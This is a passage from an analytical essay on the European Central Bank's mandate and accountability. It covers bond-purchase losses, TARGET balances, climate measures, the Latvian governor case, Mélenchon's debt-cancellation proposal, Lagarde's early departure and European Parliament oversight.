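At first, provisions covered part of the ECB's losses. Reuters' *ECB reports record loss for 2023 as rate hikes bite* (2024) gives the full 2023 loss of €7.9 billion, while the Banque de France's *Financial statements of the ECB for 2023* (2024) reports the €1.3 billion that remained after the ECB released €6.6 billion it had set aside for such risks. By 2025, interest rates had fallen and many bonds had matured. The ECB lost €1.3 billion that year, and the Bundesbank lost €8.6 billion.

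A central bank can keep operating with losses that would ruin a commercial bank, because it can always create the reserves it owes. The ECB (2026) stressed that its losses followed many years of substantial profits, resulted from policies needed for price stability, and do not prevent it from fulfilling its mandate. The Bundesbank has net equity of €363 billion because the price of gold has risen. This shows that it is financially sound, but it would have made the same gain without buying any government bonds.

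Taxpayers bear the cost because their governments no longer receive central bank profits. The Bundesbank has accumulated losses of €27.8 billion and expects to pay the German government nothing for a long time. The purchases also let governments borrow more cheaply and probably raised output and tax revenue, so these losses are not their net cost. But the losses are large for a body that no parliament can instruct. The safeguards that the Court of Justice praised in its *Weiss* ruling, such as minimum credit ratings, protect mainly against default, and these losses did not result from a default.

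Schnabel conceded in her lecture that purchases had turned interest rate risk into "taxpayer losses", made safe bonds scarce and led investors to misprice risk. She still supports buying bonds to stop a market from breaking down, but is more doubtful about buying them to stimulate the economy when interest rates can fall no further, which was the purpose of the PSPP. The benefits of buying for stimulus depend on circumstances and shrink as the central bank's holdings grow, so she wants a higher bar for such purchases in future. This is close to the weighing of benefits and side effects that the German judges demanded in 2020. However, it is one board member's view of good policy, and a later Governing Council could lower the bar again.

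### Do the purchases transfer money between countries?

The losses above fall on each country's own central bank and, through it, on its taxpayers. Some economists believe the purchases also moved income from one country to another through TARGET, the system that settles payments between banks in different euro countries.

If the Bank of Italy buys Italian bonds for €100 from Commerzbank in Frankfurt, the Bundesbank credits €100 to Commerzbank's reserve account. The Bundesbank now owes Commerzbank that amount, so it records a TARGET claim of €100 to balance the debt. The Bank of Italy records a TARGET liability of the same size. Formally, both balances are with the ECB. Breton, Gentil and Ray (2026), in *The circulation of liquidity in the euro area*, put Germany's claim at roughly €1,000 billion at the end of 2025. Italy and Spain each owed about €400 billion and France about €200 billion.

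*What Does It Take?* (Chien, Jiang, Leombroni and Lustig, 2025), the source of the estimates that Lustig cites, treats these balances as cheap loans. It compares the actual system with one in which the central banks do not pool their income and can lend to one another only by buying government bonds at market yields. The countries would have fixed exchange rates but separate currencies, so the Bundesbank would buy Italian bonds in lire whenever investors fled to the Deutsche Mark. For long-term loans to commercial banks, the economists use corporate bond yields.

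For the TARGET balances, the yearly transfer is roughly

transfer = T × (y − r)

where T is the creditor's claim, y the yield on the debtor country's bonds and r the ECB's policy rate. If T is €100 billion, y is 3 per cent and r is 0.5 per cent, the creditor forgoes €2.5 billion a year. In 2022 the Bank of Italy's TARGET liability cost it 0.20 per cent of Italian GDP before pooling. At market yields it would have cost 0.92 per cent.

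The results below are totals for 2004 to 2023, as a percentage of each country's GDP.

| Country | At actual bond yields | With yields in weaker countries 1 point higher |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Paid 10.98 | Paid 13.24 |
| France | Paid 0.34 | Paid 0.39 |
| Italy | Received 5.95 | Received 8.31 |
| Spain | Received 7.19 | Received 10.19 |

Lustig's figure for Germany, 10.9 per cent, corresponds to the first column. Garicano uses the second, and gives 13.2 per cent of GDP, or about €555 billion. The second column adjusts for the effect of the ECB's purchases, which had lowered yields in Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland. Without the purchases, these countries would have paid more to borrow, so the gap between the market rate and the ECB's rate would have been wider. Chien and colleagues therefore add one percentage point to these countries' yields, based on other researchers' estimates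 of the purchases' effect. They also report a third figure for Germany, 12.5 per cent, which is the first estimate plus the 1.5 per cent of GDP that German taxpayers provided to German banks through cheap central bank loans.

Banks in the receiving countries got much of the gain through the same kind of loan. Italian banks received a benefit worth 3.3 per cent of GDP, leaving Italian taxpayers with 2.6 per cent. Spanish banks received 5.1 per cent and Spanish taxpayers 2.1 per cent.

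Germany's total comes to about 0.55 per cent of GDP a year, but the transfers varied greatly with interest rates. In 2022 the Bank of Italy's result was 0.57 per cent of GDP better than it would have been under the alternative system. In 2023, when the ECB's rate had caught up with Italian yields, the difference was only 0.02 per cent.

### What a TARGET balance measures

Breton and colleagues, who work at the Banque de France, interpret the balances differently. They argue that a balance reflects the difference between where central banks created money and where it ended up. Since 2016, about 40 per cent of the euro area's reserves and banknotes have been on the Bundesbank's books, and about 8 per cent on the Bank of Italy's. If the Eurosystem buys €100 of bonds, of which the Bundesbank buys €26, and €40 of the new money settles in Germany, the Bundesbank records a TARGET claim of €14. When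 Breton and colleagues assume that each country's share of the money stays constant, they can reproduce most of the movements in TARGET balances since the euro began.

Germany's share is large partly because investors outside the euro area often hold their accounts at German banks. When a London fund sells an Italian bond through Frankfurt, the German claim rises although no German chose to lend to Italy. Chien and colleagues suggest that banks also prefer to hold reserves in Germany because, if the euro broke up, those reserves would probably become a stronger currency than reserves in Italy. Both explanations fit the figures, but only the second implies that Germany bears a risk for others.

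The balances sum to zero across the Eurosystem, and the interest on them goes into a common pool, which the central banks divide according to their shares in the ECB's capital. Defenders of the system infer that Germany is not subsidising anyone in particular. Chien and colleagues agree that the system works this way but see pooling as the way the transfer happens, because Germany carries more of the risk and receives only its normal share of the income. De Grauwe and Ji argued in 2012 that a purchase merely replaces one German claim on Italy (Commerzbank's bond) with another (the Bundesbank's balance). Chien and colleagues reply that the total stays the same, but the new claim pays less and the risk moves from a bank's shareholders to the taxpayer.

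The US Federal Reserve's 12 regional banks have similar accounts with one another. About once a year, in April, they largely settle them by transferring securities, mostly federal government bonds. According to the NBER's *Cross-Country Redistribution from Eurozone Monetary Policy* (2026), gains and losses on the Federal Reserve's purchases fall on all the states together because they share a federal budget. The euro area has no large common bond to settle with, and some proposals would have debtor countries pay with assets that would keep their value in a break-up. Perotti (2022), in *Understanding the German criticism of Target*, notes that most academics and practitioners have dismissed the German worries. According to Economic Policy's *The Eurozone's Target System*, he concludes that the criticism has some basis but that the proposed remedies would trigger the break-up they are meant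 to guard against.

The estimates of Chien and colleagues are best read as the price of a risk. A company that insures a house for free loses no money until there is a fire, but the owner has still received something valuable. Similarly, Germany has gone without income worth 11 per cent of its GDP that investors would have demanded for lending on the same terms, but it has not sent that money to other countries. Chien and colleagues do not claim that TARGET balances are exactly as risky as government bonds, since a country could default on its bonds and keep the euro. They also acknowledge that Germany benefits from the euro in ways they do not measure, and that doing nothing in the debt crisis might have been costly.

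Their method also depends on whether spreads are justified, because it uses market yields as the fair price of lending to Italy, and those yields include investors' fear of a break-up. If the ECB is right that part of this fear was unwarranted, part of the "transfer" is only the absence of a panic premium. Someone who trusts market prices will count all of it as a transfer. Under TPI, the ECB itself judges whether a spread is justified, and that judgement also affects whether its purchases look like monetary policy or like aid from one country to another.

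### Climate measures and their two legal routes

The ECB adopted a climate action plan in July 2021 and a more detailed package a year later. Garicano lists the main measures. From October 2022 the ECB tilted its corporate bond holdings towards companies with better climate scores, and it strengthened the tilt in February 2023. When bonds matured, it reinvested more of the proceeds in companies that were cutting their emissions, and less in heavy emitters, than their market shares implied. It has added a climate factor to its collateral rules, so that it can lend less against assets more exposed to the move away from fossil fuels. It introduced disclosure requirements for companies whose bonds serve as collateral, and in 2022 its banking supervisors tested how well banks would withstand climate shocks.

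The climate measures are tiny compared with the government bond purchases. The tilt toward greener companies affected only the ECB's new purchases of corporate bonds, and the bank has since stopped replacing bonds that mature. The dispute is mostly about the legal reasoning, which could support much larger measures.

The ECB can justify climate measures through its secondary objectives, which include a better environment, or through price stability itself. Droughts raise food prices, and dependence on imported gas exposes the euro area to energy shocks. Climate damage can also weaken banks, which affects the transmission of monetary policy. When the ECB relies on its secondary objectives, it supports a policy that elected institutions have made. The price stability argument doesn't require such a policy, only a convincing link between the climate and prices.

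The two routes can lead to different decisions. Suppose a cement company has high emissions but a government guarantees its bonds in full. The bonds are safe, so concern about climate-related losses gives the ECB no reason to hold fewer of them. But if the ECB is supporting the EU's climate policy, it may still prefer a cleaner company's bonds.

Elderson of the Executive Board argued on the ECB's blog in April 2026 that a faster move to clean energy would support price stability. In Garicano's summary, Elderson attributed the inflation of 2021 and 2022 mainly to imported fossil fuels. Energy prices in March 2022 were 44 per cent higher than a year earlier, and overall inflation reached 10.6 per cent that October. Elderson wrote that "the answer is clear" from a central bank's point of view, because a faster move to clean energy would weaken the link between European prices and world energy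 markets.

Garicano replies that inflation fell from 10.6 per cent to 2.4 per cent by December 2024 although Europe depended on fossil fuels about as much as before. This shows that the ECB can bring inflation down without an energy transition, but it does not refute Elderson, whose argument is about how large the next shock will be. Garicano's better point is that "relevance is not remit". Many policies affect prices, including those on housing, farming and wages, and governments are responsible for most of them. The ECB used similar reasoning in 2011 when it told Italy how employers should bargain over pay.

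Schnabel, too, relies mainly on price stability. She attributes much of the criticism to misinterpretation and says that central banks "are not climate policymakers". Floods, heatwaves and droughts already reduce harvests and disrupt supply, and a sudden fall in the value of polluting assets could hurt many banks at once. A central bank that ignored these risks would make worse forecasts and accept weaker collateral. Her argument is strong for forecasts, stress tests and collateral rules, which concern risks to the bank's own tasks, but weaker for the corporate bond tilt, because buying slightly fewer bonds from a cement company does very little to protect harvests or stabilise energy prices. The secondary objectives are a more natural basis for that measure.

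### Narrow goals and broad tools

Garicano sees the same process in the bond purchases, the ECB's loans to commercial banks and its climate measures. Each time, the ECB has a narrow goal and a wide choice of tools, and it decides which developments affect the transmission of monetary policy. He concludes that this combination gives it "unbounded scope". For banking, he cites the ECB's long-term loans, which it justified as an emergency measure and then continued for about a decade. At one point a bank could borrow from the ECB at −1 per cent and deposit the money there at −0.5 per cent, a riskless profit of €50 million a year on €10 billion.

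In his view, the US Federal Reserve has less legal independence than the ECB but is more effectively restrained. It has to consider both employment and prices, and each goal limits what it can do to pursue the other. The ECB has one main goal and a set of secondary ones that it interprets itself. He therefore thinks that narrowing a central bank's mandate achieves nothing unless its tools are narrowed too. He recommends that the Federal Reserve accept a cap on its balance sheet outside crises, an expiry date for every emergency facility, and a requirement to get Congress's explicit approval before buying anything but federal debt.

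The comparison with the United States supports his case less than he suggests. Lustig, who shares most of his criticism, points out that the Federal Reserve chooses its own trade-off between jobs and prices. In 2020 it decided to tolerate inflation above its target for a time so that employment could recover faster. Lustig writes that the ECB could not have done that. Two goals of equal rank can give a central bank more freedom than one, because it can justify opposite decisions by citing different goals. The Federal Reserve is restrained instead by Congress's power to change the law that governs it.

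"Unbounded" is also too strong a word for the ECB. It is barred from lending to governments, and the Court of Justice has attached conditions to its bond purchases. Schnabel's best evidence is that the ECB raised rates to 4 per cent even though this caused large losses for central banks and raised governments' borrowing costs. A bank that put governments' finances first would have hesitated. The mandate therefore determined the direction of interest rates when inflation was high, but it did much less to determine which bonds the ECB could buy or which other problems it could treat as threats to price stability. Schnabel's evidence does not address that part of Garicano's criticism.

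Schnabel and Garicano agree that the main danger is fiscal dominance, in which public debt is so high that a central bank cannot raise rates without endangering a government's solvency. By Schnabel's figures, ageing alone could add more than 30 per cent of GDP to the euro area's public debt by 2050. She wants governments to put their finances in order, whereas Garicano expects them to fail and the ECB to come under pressure to hold their borrowing costs down. TPI would then be much harder to apply. If the ECB raises rates to fight inflation and this makes a country's debt unsustainable, the wider spread on its bonds reflects the real state of its finances, which the ECB has helped to worsen. The published criteria contain no rule for such a case.

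Other critics think the ECB's main goal crowds out the Union's other aims. Like Garicano, Bobić (2024) observes in *The Monetary Policy of the European Central Bank* that the bank can define its own mandate. She compares it to Humpty Dumpty, for whom words mean whatever he chooses. But she objects that the words "without prejudice" make secondary the aims that should guide everything the Union does, and that the bank's independence makes this almost impossible to contest. She also says the ECB made value-based choices in the PSPP that arguably redistributed a significant amount of income.

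The wording of Article 127 partly bears this out. It says the bank "shall support" the Union's general economic policies, which makes the secondary objectives a duty. Schnabel's insistence that climate work belongs to the primary mandate protects the bank from the charge of making climate policy, but it leaves that duty with little practical effect, as does Elderson's argument.

The ECB would still have discretion if it paid more attention to its secondary objectives, because they can conflict. For example, a collateral rule that makes borrowing more expensive for steelmakers may reduce emissions but also eliminate jobs in a region with few others. The treaty does not rank the objectives, and some reformers want the European Parliament to do so. Without a ranking, a Governing Council that took these objectives more seriously would have to make more political choices of the kind Garicano objects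 to.

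## Latvia in 2018 and France in 2026: national politics and the people who run the bank

Twenty-one of the 27 members of the ECB's Governing Council are national central bank governors, appointed by authorities in their own countries. A country that dislikes the Council's decisions cannot change the treaties alone, but it has some power over the Council's members. Its authorities can investigate or prosecute their own governor, and its leader helps to choose the ECB's president. Latvia suspended its governor in 2018 on suspicion of bribery. In 2026 a French presidential candidate promised to prosecute the governor of the Banque de France, and the ECB's president announced that she would leave before the election.

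### The suspension of Ilmārs Rimšēvičs

In February 2018 Latvia's Anti-Corruption Office arrested Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the Bank of Latvia, on suspicion of taking a bribe to help Trasta Komercbanka, a private bank that had lost its licence in 2016. On his release, the office barred him from acting as governor, required a surety and forbade him to leave the country without permission. He could no longer attend the Governing Council, which usually meets in Frankfurt. A Riga court rejected his appeal within four days.

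Rimšēvičs sued in the Court of Justice in March, and the ECB sued three weeks later. These were the first cases under the Statute's rule limiting the dismissal of governors. That July, before the main ruling, the court's vice-president ordered Latvia to let Rimšēvičs appoint an alternate to the Governing Council, because the long absence of a voting governor could seriously harm the ECB (Smits 2020, *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice*).

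Latvia argued that the rule did not apply, since only its parliament could dismiss a governor and the Anti-Corruption Office had merely suspended him. It added that the deputy governor was equally independent and could take his place. The judges replied that even a temporary ban puts pressure on a governor, especially if the authorities may lift it depending on how he behaves. A state could also avoid review by imposing one temporary ban after another. Latvian law allowed this ban to last 22 months, potentially until his term ended in December 2019.

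The judges accepted that a state may need to suspend a governor before any trial, for example to stop him from obstructing the investigation. But the state must show the court "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019). This standard is lower than proof of guilt, which remains a matter for the criminal courts. The ECB had wanted to require a conviction by an independent court first, except in unusual cases, such as when the evidence is undisputed.

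Latvia failed to meet even the lower standard. It withheld the investigators' files as confidential, then sent 44 documents when the court's president asked for them. The judges found nothing in the documents to support the accusation and refused a late offer of further evidence. On 26 February 2019 they annulled the ban on the central bank governor performing his duties.

### Why annulment was unusual

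The Court of Justice normally annuls only the acts of EU bodies. If a national measure breaks EU law, the court declares that the state has breached its obligations, and the state must then correct the measure itself. The court's adviser, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, proposed such a declaration, and the ECB had not asked for anything stronger. The court instead annulled the Latvian measure, which let Rimšēvičs return to work at once rather than wait for Latvia to act.

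The judges justified annulment on the ground that governors are national officials who also sit on an EU body. Merely declaring the suspension unlawful would have left the governor's protection to the state that had suspended him. Daniel Sarmiento, who represented the ECB in the case, called the judgment a revolution that could change EU law forever. Smits, an alternate on the ECB's own board of review, welcomed it but doubted that the court would soon annul other kinds of national measure.

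### How the criminal case ended

The trial began in November 2019. LA.LV's *Apgabaltiesa negroza pirmās instances spriedumu bijušā Latvijas Bankas prezidenta Rimšēviča* gives the prosecution's account, in which a shareholder of Trasta offered Rimšēvičs a paid holiday in Kamchatka, in Russia's far east, in 2010 in exchange for help with Latvia's financial regulator. Two years later, according to the prosecution, Rimšēvičs asked for €500,000, half before the regulator's decision and half after it. He achieved only part of what the shareholders wanted, so they paid only the first €250,000, in cash.

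A district court convicted Rimšēvičs in December 2023, sentencing him to six years in prison and barring him from public office for five (Central Banking, *Latvian ex-governor Rimšēvičs sentenced to six years in prison*). The Riga Regional Court upheld the verdict on 1 September 2026 (Daily Baltic, *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case*, 2026). He denies the charges and told the court that nobody had proved when, where or for what he had received bribes.

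The conviction does not show that the 2019 judgment was wrong, because the judges could assess only the evidence Latvia gave them. Prosecutors had charged Rimšēvičs eight months before that judgment, so Latvia presumably had better material than it sent. But the protection against dismissal left Rimšēvičs, whom two courts have since found guilty of bribery, free to help set interest rates for the whole euro area until his term ended. Under a weaker standard, however, a government could remove a governor it disliked merely by accusing him of a crime.

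### Mélenchon's plan and the threat to prosecute Moulin

The French dispute concerns bonds that the Banque de France bought under the ECB's purchase programmes. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the candidate of the left-wing La France insoumise (LFI) in the 2027 presidential election, wants the central bank to cancel its French government bonds or turn them into perpetual debt that pays no interest. *'Chuck it in the fire.' A leading candidate in France's presidential race* (Ma, 2026) quotes his remark about the debt in its title. The banker Matthieu Pigasse supported the idea, and it had become a campaign issue by late August, according to Euronews' *Can French debt really be cancelled?* (2026).

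The economic case for the plan is that the state owns the Banque de France and therefore owes this money to itself. No saver or private investor would lose anything if the bank cancelled the bonds. The bank could carry the loss because it creates the money it uses to pay its debts. The government would then owe less and could spend more on public services.

Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president since 2019, rejected the proposal in September. Euronews' *ECB chief Christine Lagarde rejects Mélenchon's debt cancellation proposal* (2026) noted that the treaty's ban on monetary financing prevents the ECB from cancelling government debt it has bought. On 11 September the governor of the Banque de France, Emmanuel Moulin, called the plan "illegal, dangerous and useless", according to Boursorama's *Jean-Luc Mélenchon propose d'annuler la dette* (2026). Jucan's *Nu s-a mai întâmplat din 1797* (2026)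 reported that the central bank also pointed out that this had not happened since 1797. France's revolutionary government repudiated two thirds of its debt that year. Mélenchon replied that Moulin was lying, as RTL reported in *Le banquier central français ment* (2026).

On 6 October Mélenchon went further and promised that Moulin would face prosecution for "treason" if LFI came to power. Journal du Net's *Jean-Luc Mélenchon promet de poursuivre le gouverneur de la Banque de France* (2026) reports that he justified this by accusing Moulin, whom he described as a former direct aide of President Emmanuel Macron, of publicly taking sides against his own country while abroad.

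The promise would be hard to keep, because French criminal law limits treason to acts such as handing territory to a foreign power or conspiring with one, and since 2013 ministers may not give prosecutors instructions in individual cases. But a governor who expects years of legal trouble may speak more cautiously even if he would probably be acquitted.

Mélenchon has a more reasonable complaint about Moulin's part in the campaign. A governor has to be able to say that a plan for his own institution would be illegal. But when he also calls it dangerous and useless, he is judging a candidate's economic programme, and voters cannot remove him. Still, the plan depends on the central bank's accounts, so voters would be worse informed if the governor kept quiet.

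Pressure on the ECB has also come from the right. In 2025 Jordan Bardella, president of the far-right National Rally, called for talks with the bank. Ministers and central bankers meet regularly, and talks are lawful in themselves. They would conflict with Article 130 if a government used them to press the bank for help with its debts.

### What cancellation would save

Suppose the Banque de France holds a €100 bond that pays 1 per cent a year. It bought the bond with new reserves, on which it pays the ECB's deposit rate. That rate was 2.5 per cent in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *World Insights* (2026).

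| Yearly payments | Bond kept | Bond cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| State to Banque de France | €1.00 | €0 |
| Banque de France to commercial banks | €2.50 | €2.50 |
| Banque de France's loss | €1.50 | €2.50 |
| Net cost to the state and its central bank together | €2.50 | €2.50 |

The state saves €1 and its central bank loses €1, so the public sector as a whole gains nothing. On these figures, Moulin was right to call the plan useless. Turning the bond into perpetual, interest-free debt has the same effect, because a bond that never pays anything is worthless.

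The result changes when the bond matures. Normally the state would repay the €100 by borrowing from investors, perhaps at 3.5 per cent, and the reserves would disappear. If the central bank had cancelled the bond, the state would not need that new loan, but the reserves would remain and the central bank would keep paying the deposit rate on them. The public sector would save €1 a year if that rate were 2.5 per cent, but lose €0.50 if it were 4 per cent, the rate the ECB reached in 2023.

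The plan therefore replaces long-term debt with overnight debt whose interest rate the ECB sets. It might save money for some years, but much less than the face value of the cancelled bonds. If the state later had to put new capital into the Banque de France to cover the loss, it would have to borrow much of the money again.

A French government could gain more if the ECB stopped paying interest on commercial banks' reserves, but the banks would then bear the cost and probably pass some of it on to their customers. That decision would also belong to the Governing Council.

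The main danger is how other investors, who would still hold most of France's debt, would react. They might fear that a government willing to cancel one group of bonds would later cancel theirs. If they demanded an extra half a percentage point of interest, every €100 billion of new borrowing would cost €500 million more a year. Mélenchon could promise to pay private investors in full, but he would be doing so just after breaking the rules under which the central bank had bought its bonds.

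### Whether the treaties allow it

Article 123 does not mention cancelling bonds that a central bank has bought from investors. The Court of Justice has also accepted that the ECB may lose money on bonds. It upheld OMT even though the ECB had agreed to be treated the same as private creditors if a government could not pay.

A central bank that voluntarily gives up a claim is in a different position from one that loses money when a government defaults. If the Banque de France bought a bond from a pension fund for €100 and then cancelled it, the state would have received €100 that it never had to repay. The ban on lending to governments would mean little if a central bank could do this. In the Gauweiler case, the Court of Justice held that buying bonds from investors must not have the same effect as buying them directly from governments, or weaken governments' incentive to keep sound budgets.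 The Court has not ruled on voluntary cancellation, but Lagarde and Moulin are very probably right about the law.

The Banque de France could not act alone either, because it must follow the ECB's guidelines and instructions. Ma reports that Mélenchon said he would bet on finding allies in Europe. Allies could give him a majority on the Governing Council, but that majority could not set aside Article 123, which can be changed only if all 27 member states agree.

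### If a French government ignored the rules

A government determined to go ahead would first need a governor willing to carry out its order. Article 130 obliges Moulin to refuse. The government could then try to replace him, change French law or pressure him through the courts.

| What France does | Who can respond | What the Court of Justice can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses or suspends the governor | The governor or the ECB, within two months | Annul the decision |
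| Orders the cancellation, or passes a law requiring it | The Commission | Declare a breach, and impose fines if France still does not comply |
| The Banque de France cancels the bonds | The ECB | Order the Banque de France to comply |

The Latvian case strongly supports the first response. If French authorities barred Moulin from his duties during a treason investigation, the ban would count as removal from office. France would then have to show sufficient indications of serious misconduct, and criticising a candidate's plan would hardly qualify.

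The protection has gaps. The Court of Justice said in 2019 that it would not interfere with a criminal investigation, so a French prosecution could continue as long as Moulin stayed in office. In the Latvian case, the court reviewed the ban on performing the governor's duties but not the ban on leaving the country. A French travel ban could keep a governor away from Frankfurt without formally suspending him. The judges might treat such a ban as a hidden suspension, since they wanted to stop states from evading review, but they have not said so.

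Court proceedings would also be slower than the cancellation, which needs only a change in the accounts. In the Latvian case, the first interim order came five months after the suspension and the judgment after a year. The court can back interim orders with fines, and in 2021 it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for ignoring an order about its judges. But a government that had just written off billions of euros of debt might decide to accept even such a large fine.

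The ECB would probably have more influence through the bond market than through the courts. It could refuse to buy French bonds under the TPI, which requires sound policies, or stop accepting them as collateral from commercial banks. Either step would probably raise France's borrowing costs, and the second could make it hard for French banks to borrow from the Eurosystem. The Governing Council would be putting severe financial pressure on an elected government, as it did in Greece in 2015, but in the euro area's second-largest economy.

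The ECB would have a better justification than it had for its 2011 letter to Italy, because it would be defending an explicit prohibition rather than asking for labour market reforms. French voters may well want a different rule, but a French government cannot release itself from a promise it made to 26 other states, none of which has agreed to change it. The government could lawfully seek a treaty amendment or leave the EU, but both would be far harder than the plan suggests.

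### Lagarde's early departure

On 29 October 2026 the ECB announced that Lagarde would leave on 7 February 2027, nearly nine months before the end of her eight-year term. France elects a new president in spring 2027. Lagarde said she wanted more freedom to speak about public issues beyond monetary policy. Her office required political neutrality, and she no longer felt able to stay silent on broader international questions.

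Many commentators were more interested in the date of Lagarde's departure. Xinhua cites a report by the German broadcaster ARD that her departure would let Macron, the German chancellor Friedrich Merz and other leaders agree on a successor before the French vote. The worry was that gains by the far right or other Eurosceptic parties could complicate the choice. Lagarde has not said that she meant to influence the choice.

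Two German economists defended her. Marcel Fratzscher, who runs the research institute DIW, thought she had acted responsibly towards both the bank and Europe. Clemens Fuest, who heads the ifo Institute in Munich, saw a considerable risk that a radical candidate would win in France, and said that the leaders could now fill the post before the election. Markus Ferber, a German member of the European Parliament, asked whether the ECB was making itself dependent on national election dates while insisting on its independence.

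Politics has shortened an ECB presidency before. When EU leaders chose the bank's first president, Wim Duisenberg, in 1998, France wanted the job for Jean-Claude Trichet. Duisenberg said he would not serve his full eight years, and Trichet replaced him in 2003.

### A successor chosen before the French vote

On 26 November the leaders of the euro countries chose Pablo Hernández de Cos as the next president. He is a former governor of the Bank of Spain and heads the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. The choice was a political agreement, and the formal procedure, which ends with a decision by the leaders, still has to follow. In 2019 that procedure took more than three months, from Lagarde's nomination on 2 July to her appointment on 18 October. This time the leaders have about ten weeks before she leaves.

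Since the leaders who make the final decision have already agreed on him, the remaining steps are unlikely to change the result.

If Lagarde had served until the end of October 2027, the next French president would have been in office for several months and would almost certainly have helped choose her successor. Hernández de Cos's term should run until February 2035. French presidents serve five-year terms, so the winner in 2027 will probably have no say in who leads the ECB unless re-elected in 2032.

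Even so, that president could not have dictated the choice. France has about a fifth of the euro area's population and could not have blocked a candidate without allies. Xinhua quotes the economist Holger Schmieding, who expected little change in policy because the Council usually decides by consensus.

A hostile French president might still have delayed an agreement or demanded something in return for supporting it. Leaders often negotiate several posts together, and the ECB's chief economist is also due to leave in 2027. The danger Fuest described was therefore real, but it was more a difficult negotiation than a French takeover of the bank.

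The early choice can also be defended on democratic grounds. Macron and the other leaders won elections too, and they keep their powers until their terms end. Some euro country is nearly always preparing for an election, and there is no obvious reason why 20 countries should wait for French voters. Making a president who wanted to resign stay until a particular election was over would also let national politics determine the date.

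A fixed term is useful partly because nobody chooses which governments will be in power when it ends. If ECB presidents can leave early when they trust the current leaders more than the likely next ones, they gain some influence over who will choose their successors. Later presidents with very different views could do the same. Lagarde may have left for the reasons she gave, but her motive doesn't change the effect on the appointment.

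Appointments also matter more at the ECB than at a central bank whose governing law a parliament can change, because they are one of the few regular ways elected leaders can influence the ECB. Filling the post early probably protects the bank from a few months of political conflict, but it weakens an already thin link with voters. The loss is fairly small, since France is one of 21 countries and other seats on the board will become vacant. Fuest's defence may do more harm than the timing, because he presents a possible result of a free election as a reason to fill the post beforehand. French voters who already think the ECB is beyond their reach could reasonably take that as confirmation.

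## What the cases share, and proposals to give the bank a clearer authorisation

Mélenchon claims to speak for French voters, and most earlier critics of the ECB also spoke for a single country. The table compares the main disputes.

| Dispute | Power contested | Who objected | In whose name | Channel | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht, 1993 | Giving monetary policy to an unelected bank | Manfred Brunner and others | German voters | German Constitutional Court | Treaty stood; court claimed power to review EU acts |
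| Anti-fraud office, 1999–2003 | Exempting the bank from outside investigators | The Commission | The EU | Court of Justice | Bank lost its exemption |
| Ireland, 2010 | Conditions for emergency loans | Irish politicians and a journalist | The Irish public | Parliamentary inquiry, European Ombudsman | Bank published its letter in 2014 |
| Italy, 2011 | Reforms listed in a secret letter | Italian critics | Italian voters | Newspaper leak | Bank published its conditions for the next programme |
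| OMT, 2012–16 | Promise to buy bonds | Peter Gauweiler, 11,693 citizens, Die Linke | German voters and the Bundestag | German court, then Court of Justice | Promise stood, with conditions |
| Greece, 2015 | Freeze on emergency loans | Greek government | Greek voters | Referendum | Lending rose after the government accepted the lenders' terms |
| PSPP, 2015–21 | Large bond purchases | Groups around Weiss, Lucke and Gauweiler | German voters | German court, then Court of Justice | Bank published its reasons; purchases continued |
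| Latvia, 2018–19 | A state's power to suspend its governor | The governor and the ECB | The bank's independence | Court of Justice | Governor returned to work |
| TPI and climate measures, 2021–26 | New grounds for choosing bonds | Economists such as Luis Garicano | Parliaments and taxpayers | Lectures and papers | No new legal limit |
| France, 2026 | Refusal to cancel bonds | Jean-Luc Mélenchon | French voters | Election campaign | Nothing so far |

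The table suggests that objections usually come from national politicians, citizens or courts on behalf of a national electorate, and that the ECB's decisions and court rulings change what the mandate means in practice while the treaty text stays the same.

### How far the pattern holds

Court records partly support the first half of this claim. Bobić counts ten cases in which the Court of Justice interpreted monetary policy, and six of them began as questions from national courts. But German complainants appear so often largely because the 1993 judgment gave German voters an unusual right to sue. The table therefore reflects who can bring a case more than who is unhappy with the bank. EU bodies have objected too. The Commission won the anti-fraud case outright, and the European Parliament criticised the bank's part in the rescue programmes in 2014.

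The member states have not changed the ECB's objectives, now set out in Article 127, since they agreed them in 1992, and the 2013 amendment on the rescue fund did not affect them. But the bank has changed how it interprets them at least twice. In *What to Do with the ECB's Secondary Mandate*, van 't Klooster and de Boer (2022) used speeches and internal documents obtained through a freedom of information request to show that the bank decided in its 2003 strategy review to concentrate narrowly on price stability. By 2021 it was adopting a climate action plan.

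Some court rulings, however, have limited the bank's powers. Central banks under ordinary statutes also reinterpret their mandates, as the Federal Reserve did in 2020, but Congress could have responded with a new law.

### The European Parliament's hearings

Unlike a German court, the European Parliament represents voters in every euro country. *The ECB's accountability to the European Parliament 2019-2024* (Dreher, Hernborg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Parliament questions the bank. Most of the arrangements go beyond what the treaty requires. The ECB's president answers questions from the economic committee every quarter. Members can also write to the president, and the bank sent 175 replies between 2019 and 2024. Each year the Parliament passes a resolution on the bank's annual report, and since 2016 the bank has published a written response. *Overseeing the European Central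 Bank in Banking Supervision* notes that the ECB often calls independence and accountability "two sides of the same coin".

In June 2023 the presidents of the two institutions signed an exchange of letters that set out these practices. The Parliament had approved the text by 614 votes to 15, with 5 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and ECB formalise transparency and accountability practices* (2023). The letters cover matters such as how hearings are conducted and the publication of written questions and answers. They make it harder for a future ECB president to drop the practices quietly, but they do not let the Parliament block a decision or send it back. The bank had said in its *Feedback on the input provided by the European Parliament* that it would answer requests for scrutiny "in line with the provisions of EU primary law", which includes the ban on instructions.

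The Parliament has no vote on interest rates or bonds, and it hears the ECB's explanation after the decision. It has more influence over the bank's other work. In banking supervision, it must approve the chair of the supervisory board, and the bank has to send it a meaningful record of the board's proceedings. The digital euro, a planned electronic form of cash, needs a law passed by the Parliament and the Council. A member of the Executive Board discussed the project with the economic committee in ten public sessions between October 2020 and July 2024. Dreher and colleagues call this approach unique because the committee heard about design choices before the Governing Council had endorsed them.

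The EU's Court of Auditors cannot fill this gap. Its remit covers whether the ECB overpaid for a building or organised its staff badly, but not whether €2 trillion of bond purchases were worth their cost. Even within that remit, it has had difficulty getting information. In reports published in 2016 and 2018, the auditors complained that the bank had withheld documents they needed to audit its banking supervision. In 2019 the two institutions agreed on rules for sharing such documents.

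### What members ask, and what changes as a result

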